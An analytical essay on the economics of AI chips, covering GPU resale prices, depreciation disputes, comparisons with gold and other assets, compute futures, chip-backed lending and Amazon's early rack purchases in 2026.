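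Barkr sells valuations of loan collateral, with a warranty backed by the insurer Munich Re. It gains if lenders accept GPUs as sound collateral, as its report argues they should. This doesn't make its index wrong, but the overall gain is less reassuring because it was uneven. The index fell from 113.9 in June 2025 to 105.5 in December, and a 7.65 percent jump in March 2026 accounted for a large part of the total gain.

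Because the index tracks only secondhand prices, it also leaves out the drop from a chip's new price to its first resale price, which may be the largest loss. Barkr estimates that a GPU loses 30 to 40 percent of its list price in the first year of use, and that its price then stays steady for two to four years.

Between the third quarter of 2024, when Barkr's resale index began, and March 2026, resale prices rose moderately and contract rents were flat. SemiAnalysis' one-year contracts averaged about $2.30 at the start of that period and $2.35 at the end. Only short-term rents fell sharply, by 37 percent on the composite index. Barkr's main conclusion is that resale prices are steadier than rents, but it compares its index's rise to a record with a 60 to 70 percent fall in H100 rents from their 2024 peak, which is a different starting date.

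Reports about the A100 seem to contradict the index. Barkr says used A100s sell for $10,000 to $15,000. Philpot, whose employer Luxor trades computing hardware, found offers from $7,800 for a refurbished version with less memory to $18,900 for one with more. But Philpot also found a used board with eight A100s for about $14,500, or about $1,800 a chip. An owner who had paid $10,000 per chip and sold at $1,800 would have lost more than 80 percent.

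Both kinds of report can be accurate. The $18,900 product is a card that fits into an ordinary server. The board needs a compatible server with its own processors, memory and power supply, and few buyers have a spare one. Dealers often test their chips and offer a warranty, which informal sellers may not do. The high prices are also mostly asking prices, and an overpriced chip may stay listed for months. Barkr's index combines all models, so strong demand for H200s could raise it while A100s became cheaper. The A100 was already four years old when the index began, and may have lost much of its value by then.

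For the H100, used servers with eight chips cost about $150,000 to $180,000 in early 2026, according to Philpot. Hashrate Index's *Announcement*, also from Luxor, gives asking prices from later in the year:

| Eight-chip server | Median asking price | Per chip |
|---|---|---|
| B300, new | $544,280 | $68,035 |
| H100, new | $324,438 | $40,555 |
| H100, refurbished | $246,000 | $30,750 |

The apparent $80,000 rise in the price of used H100 servers within the year overstates any gain, because the early prices are for used machines and the later one is for refurbished machines, which Philpot says sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more. If those points are a share of the price of a new server, the equivalent used price later in the year would be about $165,000 to $197,000, a modest gain at most. More expensive memory inside the server may account for some of that gain.

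The price of new chips matters more. A refurbished H100 costs 24 percent less than a new one, but buyers of computing power would also consider a B300. In Nvidia's benchmarks, which Barkr cites, the B200 trains large models about twice as fast as an H100. If a B300 is at least as fast as a B200, a new B300 costs no more than about $34,000 for each H100's worth of training. A refurbished H100 is only about 10 percent cheaper than that, before counting the extra electricity it uses. The H100 looks even less competitive for running large models, where Blackwell chips such as the B300 usually have a larger advantage. The H100's resale price has held up largely because new computing power is expensive and hard to get, so that price would probably fall if B300s became cheaper.

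These prices may not apply to chips in storage. Barkr finds that a chip's secondhand price depends most on whether it is running in a data center with secure power. It warns that valuing the hardware alone overstates the worth of undeployed chips and understates the worth of those in a good site. A resale index that combines the two is a poor guide to what a company could get for stored chips.

### The dispute over how long chips last

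In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the hyperscalers of overstating their profits. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 because they spread the cost of their chips over five or six years. He put the chips' useful life at two or three years, based on how often Nvidia releases new ones. Burry also held options that would gain value if Nvidia's shares fell.

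Depreciation adds up to the same total on any schedule, so a longer schedule only changes when a company records the expense. If the company buys more hardware every year, a long schedule makes its current profits look higher than a short one would. The postponed expense lowers its profits later, when its spending slows or it has to write off chips early.

The large firms disagree about how many years to depreciate their servers over. Amazon used three years until 2020, and by 2023 Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all moved to six. In 2025 Amazon cut the period to five years for some servers because AI technology was developing faster. This change reduced its net income by $677 million over nine months. At about the same time, Meta lengthened its period to five and a half years, which lowered its depreciation by $2.9 billion. Among the neoclouds, CoreWeave uses six years, Lambda five and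 Nebius four.

Nvidia replied that old chips have plenty of buyers. A spokesperson said that owners move them from training to inference and then to other computing work. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s sold six years earlier were still fully used. In September 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described Nvidia's hardware as durable, productive assets in high rental demand. Full use is evidence against a two-year working life, but it doesn't show that owners earn enough to justify the purchase price, because a chip is worth running whenever its rent covers its running cost.

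In a post for Princeton CITP, Kshirsagar set out three conditions that would have to hold for Nvidia's argument to support depreciation schedules of five or six years. There must be enough buyers to absorb the old chips at good prices, new supply must not swamp the market, and rents must show strong demand for old hardware. Kshirsagar thought all three failed. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-center products a year, far more than the likely buyers of used chips could absorb. Kshirsagar compared each new generation of chips to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25 to 30 percent of their value a year. Kshirsagar also argued that rents of $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100 were barely above the cost of operating them.

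The argument about rents was doubtful from the start, because Dylan Patel's estimate of $1.40 an hour for an H100 includes the purchase price as well as running costs. Rents then rose in 2026, reversing the trend the argument relied on. Demand for old chips was strong by Kshirsagar's own third condition. The other two conditions are still largely untested, because most chips from the current boom haven't reached the used market. Philpot expects them to arrive between 2028 and 2030.

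The most striking evidence that AI chips have long lives comes from CoreWeave. In August 2026 its chief executive, Mike Intrator, disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. He said that pricing for older chips was "at or above where it was years ago", and had earlier said that a batch of H100s coming off a contract was rebooked at 95 percent of the original price. The nine years of use in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* are counted from the A100's launch, not from deployment as the headline says. Chips that CoreWeave installed in 2022, for example, would be about seven years old in 2029.

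Even so, a customer has agreed to pay for these chips at an age when they could already be fully depreciated on a six-year schedule. This is good evidence that some A100s will be worth running for that long, but the contract's end date doesn't show its price or what the whole fleet will earn. Microsoft retired its V100 cloud service in 2025, about seven and a half years after the chip's launch, but the chips it added in later years had shorter working lives.

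Resale prices are a more direct check, and for early H100s they have been much closer to a six-year depreciation schedule than a three-year one. Suppose a company paid $300,000 for a server with eight H100s in early 2023. Three years later, a six-year schedule would value it at $150,000 and a three-year schedule at nothing. Used servers of this kind were selling for $150,000 to $180,000 at that point.

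But Burry's estimate covers 2026 to 2028, when most of the depreciation will be on newer and more expensive machines. A B300 server bought for $544,000 in late 2026 would have to be worth about $272,000 in late 2029 to match a six-year schedule, and nobody can check yet whether it will be. The owner would also have bought during a shortage, and would lose money if prices returned to normal, even with chips that worked perfectly.

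### Lasting value or a shortage?

A shortage explains the record so far better than lasting value does. H100s have held up much better than their critics predicted in late 2025, and those who said the chips would soon be uneconomical to run were wrong. But rents on one-year contracts fell 44 percent over about two and a half years before the shortage raised them, and in April 2026 they were still below their 2023 level, even before adjusting for inflation. How well an owner did depended heavily on when they needed the money.

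Prices in long contracts also suggest that customers expect computing power to get cheaper. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million a year per megawatt of capacity. Five-year contracts at other companies brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million, nearer to the cost of building the capacity, which was $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years. Short-term customers were paying extra because capacity was scarce. The gap exaggerates the expected fall in prices, though, because five-year customers tend to be very large, and providers accept less from them partly because a long contract makes it easier to borrow.

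Silicon Data's figures for the B200 show the same pattern. Its spot rent rose 28 percent between May and November, while rents on 12-month contracts rose 22 percent and those on 24-month contracts rose 14 percent. In April, by contrast, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some customers were paying more than the on-demand price to secure capacity for longer. By August, MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* discussed the claim that computing power had become more expensive for immediate use than for later delivery.

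Some signs of a reversal appeared in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply", meaning a commercial surplus rather than the overhang discussed in writing on AI risk. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rent from $15.50 an hour to about $11 and that Anthropic was handing back chips. Parekh added that US curbs on Chinese companies' access to chips in Southeast Asia could free up more. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported brokers' accounts of start-ups that had rented too much.

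It is too early to call this a collapse. The new SpaceX rate is still more than twice what a B200 rented for in April, and the H100's rent rose 2 percent in the last full week of November while the B300's fell 6 percent. But a fall could spread from the newest chips to older ones, because many customers rent an H100 only when they can't get anything better.

Chip owners also have reason to worry about demand for AI. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that GPU rents rose during 2026 while the price of AI output plunged, as cheap open models spread and OpenAI and Anthropic undercut each other. Use of AI surged, but spending on it slowed sharply, most of all among the heaviest business users. More efficient models can offset some of the fall in prices by producing more output per chip. Unless they offset all of it, the companies that rent chips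 will earn less from each one while paying more for it, which they can't do indefinitely.

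## How closely do AI chips resemble gold and other commodities?

Miners produced a record 3,672 tonnes of gold in 2025, according to the World Gold Council's *You asked, we answered* (2026). That brought the total above ground to 219,891 tonnes, so the stock grew by about 1.7 percent. Output was another 3 percent higher in the first half of 2026, according to the Council, but that barely changes the stock's growth rate.

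The stock of AI computing power grew about 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page of estimates as of November 2026. Epoch AI also found that the stock of Nvidia chips alone had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Its early 2026 estimate for all major designers was 3.3-fold a year since 2022. These figures are based on sales, so they include chips that nobody has switched on yet.

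Suppose one investor owns 1 percent of the world's gold, another owns 1 percent of its AI computing power, and neither buys any more. If the latest growth rates continued for three years, the gold investor's share would fall to 0.95 percent and the computing investor's to less than 0.06 percent. At those rates, about 85 percent of AI computing power would be less than two years old at any time, compared with about 3 percent of gold.

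### Gold and chips on the same tests

| Test | Gold | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | Almost indestructible, and new gold is no better than old | Most work for years, but the same performance costs about a third less each year |
| Yearly growth of the stock | 1.7 percent | About 160 percent |
| Cost of storing $26,000 worth for a year | About $3,100 in interest, plus a vault fee | About $14,000 |
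| Interchangeable units | Yes, by weight and purity | Prices of used H100s of similar age differ by 40 to 70 percent |
| Ease of sale | About $361 billion traded a day | Brokers and matching services |

The storage cost is for the H100 in the worked example, whose rent falls by 25 percent a year. It consists of about $10,900 in lost value and $3,100 in interest at 12 percent. Gold's price can also fall, but not because the gold ages.

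In *How GPUs Became the Newest Financial Asset*, Friedman puts a used H100 at $18,000 to $25,000 in its first year, $12,000 to $18,000 in its second and $7,000 to $12,000 after that. The buyer of a used chip needs to know how hard the last owner ran it and what equipment comes with it, whereas a gold dealer can weigh and test a bar without asking who owned it.

The gold market is also far larger. Traders exchanged about 3,000 tonnes a day in 2025, according to World Gold Council data reported by the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad (2026). Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $60 billion on new AI chips in the whole last quarter of 2025, a sixth of the value of one day's gold trading.

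### Why better chips matter more than the number of old ones

The number of H100s has almost stopped growing. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly spending on H100s and H200s fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion at the end of 2025. Some existing chips will also break. H100s could soon be scarcer than gold by count, but customers pay for computation, and newer chips supply more of it.

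At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on a GB300 bought about 2.3 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on an H100. Across all the chips in Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a likely range of 36 to 66 percent. At 49 percent, a given amount of performance costs a third less after one year and 70 percent less after three. Gold owners don't face this problem, because newly mined gold is no better than the gold they already hold.

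The improvement comes in bursts. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. Epoch AI's data end in 2025, and new servers have since become more expensive. But peak performance understates the newer chips' advantage for some tasks. When Epoch AI also accounted for memory and the links between chips, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year.

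Gold supply responds slowly even when prices are high. A new mine usually takes more than a decade to reach full production, and the world's largest mine produced only 65 tonnes in 2024. In the World Gold Council's model, 25 extra tonnes lower the price by about 1 percent, so another mine that size would lower it by less than 3 percent. The ten largest gold miners produce 27 percent of total output. By contrast, Nvidia's chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the company makes its money by selling chips that outperform its old ones.

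dshr (2025), in *Depreciation*, a blog post on AI hardware, quotes a remark that Nvidia's Jensen Huang made in March 2025. Once Blackwell chips shipped in volume, Huang said, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". (Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200.) The prediction was wrong for 2026, when H100 rents rose. They could rise only because demand grew even faster than the supply of computing power. An owner of chips needs this to happen again every year, whereas the gold price can hold steady with only slightly more demand each year.

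### How owners sell chips

Owners of used chips mostly sell through brokers or online listings. In July 2026, Compute Exchange, a company that arranges rentals of AI chips, opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s. A buyer submits a request, and Compute Exchange finds a supplier and helps with the transaction and transport, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Requests have ranged from hundreds of chips to tens of thousands.

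The large requests are a sign of demand for old hardware. But a matching service doesn't guarantee a buyer, so an owner who has to sell within a week may still have to accept a low price.

Compute Exchange also has close ties to Silicon Data, which produces one of the main price indices. Carmen Li is chief executive of Compute Exchange and founded Silicon Data. Don Wilson co-founded Compute Exchange and founded the trading firm DRW, which backs Silicon Data. Some of the same people therefore have an interest in both a market for used chips and the index that new futures contracts would use.

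### Futures on an hour that nobody can store

A futures contract fixes a price today for something at a later date. CME Group, which runs several US futures exchanges, has designed one contract on Silicon Data's H100 rental index and another on its B200 index. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, each contract covers 730 hours of one chip, or about a month, and traders can buy or sell contracts for months up to three years ahead. The contracts settle in cash, so traders don't exchange any computing time.

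Suppose a neocloud sells an H100 contract at $2.74 an hour, and the index stands at $2.20 when the contract settles. The neocloud receives 54 cents for each of the contract's 730 hours, or about $394. This makes up for the lower rent its chip now earns. If the index had risen, the neocloud would have paid out on the contract and earned more from the chip.

CME Group planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October 2026, but Campbell, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) would not approve the contracts in time. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reported that the review period would end on 9 November. In *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, Bautzer (2026) reported that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, questioned why the review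 was taking so long when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product.

Traders can't price GPU compute futures the way they price gold futures. Suppose it costs $50 in interest and $2 in storage to hold $1,000 of gold for a year. Gold for delivery in a year should then cost about $1,052. If it cost $1,100, a trader could borrow $1,000, buy gold, store it, agree to sell it in a year and keep $48 without taking any risk. Nobody can do this with an hour of H100 time, because it can't be stored for later. 杨, in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, cites recent research that makes the same point about AI computing.

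The price of next year's H100-hours therefore depends mainly on the rents traders expect, adjusted for risk. If enough people traded the contracts, three years of futures prices would be a public forecast of how quickly an H100 loses its earning power. Anyone valuing a chip could use those prices for the first three years of rents in the discounted-rent formula.

### Why one H100-hour is not like another

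H100 rental services also differ in networking, storage, software, support and reliability, according to the consulting firm BCG. An H100 linked to thousands of others by a fast network can help train a large model efficiently, but an identical chip with a slow connection can't.

A chip's value also depends on its location. According to Friedman, an H100 is worth more in Iceland, where power is cheap and the climate is cold, than in Singapore. But customers may not be able to use the cheaper location, because moving large amounts of data costs money and some services have to respond to users immediately.

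Oil also varies in quality, but tankers can carry it to wherever the price is highest, so a barrel in Houston and one in Rotterdam cost within a few dollars of each other. BCG thinks AI computing is more like electricity, whose price varies by location. On a connected grid, power flows from cheap areas to expensive ones until the price difference is close to the cost of transmission. Computing jobs can move similarly, but only if their data and deadlines allow it.

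These differences weaken a hedge because the owner's rent may not move with the index, which traders call basis risk. Suppose a provider planned to sign two-year contracts for B200s in November 2026 and hedged in May by selling futures at the spot price. Spot rents then rose twice as fast as two-year rents, so for every $100 of rent, the provider would have lost $28 on the futures and gained only $14 from the higher contract rate. A provider that rents out its chips at short notice would have been much better protected.

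BCG recommends separate benchmarks for different regions, and long contracts that charge the index price plus or minus a fixed amount for each provider. A more specific index would more closely match the rent an owner receives, but it would be based on fewer deals, making it less reliable and easier for one large trader to influence.

### How companies borrow against chips

Despite these problems, lenders accept AI chips as collateral. A typical loan works like this:

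1. A neocloud signs a contract to rent chips to a customer for several years.
2. The neocloud sets up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that holds the chips and the right to the customer's payments.
3. Lenders pay for part of the chips and register a legal claim on them, which normally puts the lenders ahead of later creditors.
4. The customer's rent covers the running costs and the loan payments, and the neocloud keeps what is left.
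5. If the payments stop, the lenders can take the chips and any remaining rights under the contract.

CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its chips in August 2023 and another $7.5 billion in May 2024. Around the start of 2026, Friedman put its total debt at $14.2 billion, billions of it secured mainly by H100s and H200s.

Friedman says the interest on these loans has fallen dramatically. CoreWeave's early loans carried rates 13 percentage points above a standard benchmark, while AAA-rated bonds backed by GPUs paid only about 1.1 points above it by early 2025. This comparison exaggerates the fall, because AAA bondholders are normally paid first and other investors absorb the first losses. Such bonds would have carried lower rates than CoreWeave's loans in 2023 too.

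Lenders have two sources of protection: the customer's contract and the resale price of the chips. To compare them, suppose an SPV buys a server with eight H100s for $300,000. It borrows 70 percent of the price, or $210,000, and repays the loan in equal parts over four and a half years, the terms BCG assumes in its model. At 9 percent interest, the SPV must pay the lender about $66,000 in the first year. If the customer pays $2.40 an hour for each chip, the server brings in about $126,000 that year after running costs, nearly twice the loan payments.

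If the customer goes bankrupt after two years, the SPV still owes about $117,000. By Friedman's estimates, eight H100s of that age would sell for $56,000 to $96,000, so the lenders would lose money. At the prices Philpot found in early 2026, a used server would sell for $150,000 to $180,000, and the lenders would recover everything. They can't count on the higher price, because a customer is most likely to go bankrupt when demand for AI falls, which is also when used chips are hardest to sell.

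The lender's main protection is therefore the contract, so its most important judgment is whether the customer will pay. BCG warns that many of these borrowers depend on one or two customers. Nvidia invests in CoreWeave and Lambda, which use Nvidia's chips as collateral to buy more of them. Its backing may reassure lenders, but in a downturn Nvidia, its customers and their collateral could lose value together. A lender with gold as collateral can usually recover its money even if the borrower's business fails.

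### Amazon's plan to sell chips and rent them back

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted to transfer about $8 billion worth of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips to a special purpose vehicle (SPV) and lease them back. The SPV would raise money from outside investors by issuing debt and selling a 10 percent equity stake (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back*). Each unit contains two Blackwell GPUs and costs an estimated $60,000 to $70,000, so the sale would cover about 114,000 to 133,000 units.

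These chips are reportedly already in data centers, unlike the racks that Amazon keeps in warehouses. Deutscher reports five sites, while 凤凰网's *消息称亚马逊考虑剥离并回租80亿美元英伟达Grace Blackwell AI芯片* (2026) reports more than ten across five US states.

The Chinese report adds that the SPV is likely to receive an investment-grade credit rating. Chips that lose value quickly could hardly support that rating without Amazon's promise to pay rent. The press accounts don't give the length of the lease, which determines who bears the risk of obsolescence. If Amazon has to pay rent for most of the chips' useful lives, the investors are in effect lending it money, but if Amazon can return the chips after two or three years, the investors could be left with hardware that few people want.

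The sale would remove the chips from Amazon's balance sheet and keep the SPV's debt off it, which could help protect Amazon's credit rating. Amazon is still buying AI chips, and in August it agreed to buy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs through 2028. But the plan suggests that Amazon wants to use the chips more than it wants to own them. A company that saw chips as a good store of value would have less reason to sell them.

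### Bitcoin miners and leased aircraft

Bitcoin mining machines are a closer comparison than gold. The Bitcoin network pays miners a preset number of new coins about every ten minutes, and on average each machine earns a share equal to its share of the network's total computing speed. Ignoring transaction fees:

Income from a machine = its share of total computing speed × new coins issued × price of Bitcoin

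When other miners install faster machines, an older one earns less even if it works perfectly. Mining companies often depreciate their machines over five years, but dshr argues that this is much too long. Paul Butler found that recent machines would stop earning coins after about four years. dshr points out that the owner should switch a machine off sooner, once the coins no longer pay for its electricity. Alex de Vries and Christian Stoll, who took electricity into account, estimated a useful life of about 15 months.

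dshr expects AI chips to lose value in much the same way. If a borrower defaulted a year after receiving its chips, a lender using a five-year schedule would value them at 80 percent of their cost, but dshr thinks a buyer might pay only 20 percent. So far, H100s have done far better than this, because used servers still sold for at least half of their original price after about three years.

Owners of AI chips have avoided the miners' problem because the total income from chips isn't fixed. If it had been, a 2.6-fold rise in computing power would have cut an old chip's rent by about 62 percent in a year. But customers spent much more on computing, and rents rose. Mining income can also grow if the price of Bitcoin rises, but not just because miners add more machines. Mining also shows that a machine can be a poor store of value even when many people treat what it produces as a good one.

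Aircraft are much better collateral than chips. Friedman notes that a Boeing 737 can earn money for 20 to 30 years, and that decades of aircraft leasing have given lenders well-tested legal and financial arrangements. A loan of four and a half years covers 90% of the life of a chip that lasts five years, but 18% of the life of an aircraft that flies for 25.

New aircraft also improve slowly. The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, burns roughly 15 percent less fuel than the version airlines began flying about 20 years earlier. The performance per dollar of AI chips has recently improved by more than that every year. If one airline stops paying, the owner can lease the aircraft to another. Chips are easy to ship, but their next user needs a building with enough power and cooling.

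### What would make chips more like money?

Electricity is a better analogy than gold. An hour of computing is like a unit of electricity, and a chip is like part of a power station. In a shortage, a power station can be a very profitable investment, and its owner can borrow against its contracts. But its value comes from what it produces, and new power stations can reduce its income. AI chips are also productive assets, and limited factory capacity, memory and power have made them scarce.

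Gold's price depends much less on use than an AI chip's does. According to Aletihad, technology and other industrial uses account for only about 10 percent of the gold above ground. Most of the rest is jewelry, bars and official reserves, which people hold partly because they expect others to want gold in the future. Few people would hold an AI chip for that reason alone.

Better markets would give chips some of gold's advantages. Indices and futures make rental prices easier to compare and hedge, and resale platforms help owners find buyers. Friedman also describes companies such as GAIB and USD.AI, which sell GPU-backed digital tokens that investors can trade at any hour. These tools could make chips easier to sell and cheaper to borrow against, but they wouldn't stop chips from becoming obsolete.

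Chips would become more like money if their performance per dollar stopped improving, perhaps because designers reached a physical limit or governments restricted the production of better chips. An H100 would then lose value mainly through wear, which storage would prevent. The supply of chips would also have to grow slowly, and people would have to accept chips, or claims on computing time, as payment because they expected to spend them later. Even then, an owner with access to electricity would usually earn more by running a chip than by storing it.

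## Why do companies buy chips before they can use them?

Mills keep spare wheat and refineries keep spare oil, sometimes even when they expect prices to fall. Economists' theory of storage explains when a stock is worth the cost of holding it. The theory also helps with AI chips, because leaving chips idle when electricity is available is very different from buying them while waiting for electricity.

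### The theory of storage

John Maynard Keynes (1936), in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, observed that some assets produce something for their owner, and that nearly all assets except money cost something to keep. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor used these ideas to explain why traders hold stocks of commodities. Cristiano and Paesani, in *Kaldor and the relationship between ‘normal backwardation’ and the theory of storage*, write Kaldor's result as an equation:

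Expected price − current price = interest + storage and wastage − convenience yield + risk premium

The convenience yield is the benefit of having the goods at hand. A mill with wheat in its silo can keep running when a delivery is late. The risk premium is the extra return holders want because the price may differ from what they expect.

The equation describes a whole market after traders have bought and sold as much as they want. A single company gains from holding stock only if the expected price rise plus the convenience yield is greater than the total of interest, storage, wastage and the risk premium. Chip prices are usually expected to fall as the chips become obsolete, so the convenience yield has to cover that loss as well.

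Kaldor thought that the convenience yield would fall sharply once a company had more stock than it needed. The first week's worth of spare wheat protects a mill from most late deliveries, while the tenth adds little protection. Gorton, Hayashi and Rouwenhorst (2007), in *The Fundamentals of Commodity Futures Returns*, found this pattern in data on 31 commodities from 1969 to 2006, with the convenience yield falling nonlinearly as stocks grew. The theory therefore gives companies a reason to hold some chips in advance, but not an unlimited number.

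Speculating on resale prices is a weaker reason to buy chips early. According to Kaldor, people can speculate in a good only if it is easy to sell and cheap to hold, so it must be standardized, durable and valuable for its size. He excluded machines because they weren't standardized enough. AI chips are small and valuable, but they are machines, and used ones are hard to sell quickly at a good price.

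### What six idle months cost

If a company could rent out a B300 at $7.50 an hour for 80 percent of the time, leaving it idle for six months (about 4,380 hours) would mean giving up about $26,000 in rent. That is more than a third of the $68,000 per-chip price of a new B300 server. If running the chip costs $1.20 an hour, twice the figure used earlier for an H100, the loss after subtracting those costs is about $21,000.

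The example is cautious for late 2026. EconoTimes reported a spot price of $10.85 an hour for the B300 on 28 November. At that price, the same six months would bring in about $38,000 before running costs, although an owner with many chips would probably get less per chip.

An owner who expects chip prices to rise can run the chip while waiting, so the only gain from leaving it idle is that an unused chip sells for more than a used one. Refurbished H100s cost 24 percent less than new ones in late 2026. If six months of use lowered the price of a B300 by the same percentage, the owner would lose about $16,000, which is less than the $21,000 of income from running it. The real loss would probably be smaller, since most refurbished H100s are much older than six months.

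### When there is no power

This calculation applies only if the owner has somewhere to plug the chip in. Without power, the chip can't earn rent, so the owner gives up nothing by leaving it idle. The realistic alternatives to holding an idle chip are selling it to someone who has power or delaying the purchase.

A company whose new building will get electricity in six months can buy a B300 now or wait. If it buys now, it pays about $4,100 in interest at 12 percent a year, and perhaps $300 for storage and insurance. It also loses money if the price falls in the meantime, but it will have the chip when the power comes on. If it waits, it may find that every B300 is sold out, and it loses about $3,500 in income, after running costs, for each month it has power but no chip.

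The table shows how much delay the early purchase has to prevent before it pays for itself. It leaves out the risk premium.

| Change in the chip's price over six months | Extra cost of buying now | Delay that buying now must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Up 10 percent | None (a gain of $2,400) | None |
| No change | $4,400 | 1.3 months |
| Down 10 percent | $11,200 | 3.2 months |
| Down 20 percent | $18,000 | 5.1 months |

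If the price won't change, a company that sees a 50 percent chance of a three-month delay would lose an average of 1.5 months by waiting, so it should buy now. If it expects the price to fall 10 percent, it should wait. Waiting also helps when a new generation is close, because the company may be able to buy a better chip for the same building.

High rents therefore discourage companies with power from leaving chips idle, but encourage companies still waiting for power to buy early, because they would lose more income if the building were ready before the chips arrived. At $10.85 an hour, buying six months early at a stable price would be justified even if it prevented a delay of less than a month. A shortage should lead to a lot of early buying and very little deliberate idling, and chips bought early will accumulate in warehouses when buildings are late.

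In principle, both sides would gain if a company sold its stored chips to one with spare power, since the buyer could start earning money from them at once. But few companies have spare power, and those that do are often competitors. The seller would also have to replace the chips later, possibly at a higher price.

### Amazon's early purchases

Amazon is the best-documented case. In October 2026, Business Insider reported on internal emails from August about a new process called Early Rack Receipt. According to TechSpot's *“Dark GPUs” at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout*, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion worth a month after that for the foreseeable future.

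Amazon had normally paid for servers only once they were in a data center. Until then, its suppliers carried the cost, according to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. Under Early Rack Receipt, Amazon takes ownership and pays earlier in the supply chain. If a data center is then finished late, Amazon's own money is tied up in the racks.

Some AWS sites had room for more racks but not enough electricity to switch them on, so Amazon put the racks in intermediate warehouses. At least one supply team complained that it had no clear forecast of how they would get into data centers.

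An Amazon spokesperson replied that the company regularly keeps finished hardware near where it will be used, so that workers can install it as soon as power is ready. The spokesperson called this "best business practice" and denied that Amazon as a whole lacked a clear plan for installing the racks.

Both accounts can be true. Keynes distinguished stock that a business keeps on purpose, to avoid interruptions, from surplus stock that it holds because it misjudged. Racks stored for a few weeks near a site that is about to get power belong to the first kind, and racks with no forecast installation date look more like the second. The emails show how much hardware Amazon expected to receive, but the press coverage doesn't include how much was in storage or for how long.

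#### Was the stock too large?

Amazon's managers knew early buying was expensive. Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs AWS's infrastructure, told staff in September that the company's forecasts changed almost daily, and that an extra eight weeks' stock of equipment could tie up billions of dollars. At the same meeting, AWS's finance chief, John Felton, jokingly congratulated Kalyanaraman on turning the whole company's free cash flow negative. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was minus $7.6 billion for the year to June.

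A rough calculation shows why Amazon might accept this. At $3 billion a month, eight weeks' stock is worth about $5.5 billion. If Amazon can borrow at 5 percent, holding that stock for a year costs about $275 million in interest. At $68,000 per chip, the racks would contain about 81,000 chips, which could earn about $280 million a month after running costs at the rent in the example. Preventing one month's delay for that many chips would therefore cover a year's interest.

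But if obsolescence cut the price of GB300 racks by 20 percent each year, a permanent stock of this size would cost Amazon another $1.1 billion a year. To be worth keeping, the stock would then have to prevent about five months of delay in total. It could plausibly do that if deliveries are often late, but not if Amazon could get most racks when it asked for them.

Amazon's total supply of electricity doesn't seem to be the problem. On the same assumptions, $3 billion buys about 44,000 chips, which would need perhaps 100 megawatts including their racks and cooling. Amazon said in its summary of chief executive Andy Jassy's 2026 shareholder letter that AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, an average of about 325 megawatts a month. Amazon also needs that power for its own Trainium chips and ordinary servers, but the comparison suggests that many racks were waiting for particular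 sites rather than for more power overall.

### A place in the queue

With Early Rack Receipt, Amazon brought its payments forward because another buyer might otherwise have taken the racks, according to SecurityDog (2026) in *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?*. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, gives the same reason and quotes Kalyanaraman as saying that Amazon does better when it spends capital as late as possible. If so, Amazon would pay early only under pressure.

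According to Amazon's summary, its customers had also reserved a significant share of its Trainium4 chips about 18 months before they would be widely available. Two large customers asked to buy all of Amazon's 2026 capacity of Graviton, its ordinary server processor, but Amazon refused because other customers needed it too.

When sellers ration a product, buyers have a reason to order more than they need, hoping to receive enough. The extra orders make the shortage look worse than it is, and orders can fall suddenly once supply improves. The unsold servers that The Information described in late November 2026 would fit this pattern, although weaker demand or tighter US rules could also explain them.

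In August, Amazon ordered another 2 million Nvidia GPUs on top of the more than 1 million it already planned to install, starting in 2026. Fierce Network's *AWS massively upsizes its Nvidia GPU order* reports that Amazon said demand had exceeded its expectations. Amazon doesn't seem to have been over-ordering, because buyers rarely triple an order they don't expect to use, though its forecast could still be wrong.

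### Readiness for late buildings

According to Amazon's summary, the company pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers, depending on the component. Early payment is therefore normal in this business. In 2026, early payment extended to the racks, which are among the most expensive components and lose value fastest.

Amazon said customers had already committed to a substantial part of the capacity it would buy in 2026, including more than $100 billion from OpenAI. It also said it was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it. If Amazon had a powered building but no racks, it would lose rental income and might fail to deliver capacity it had promised to a customer.

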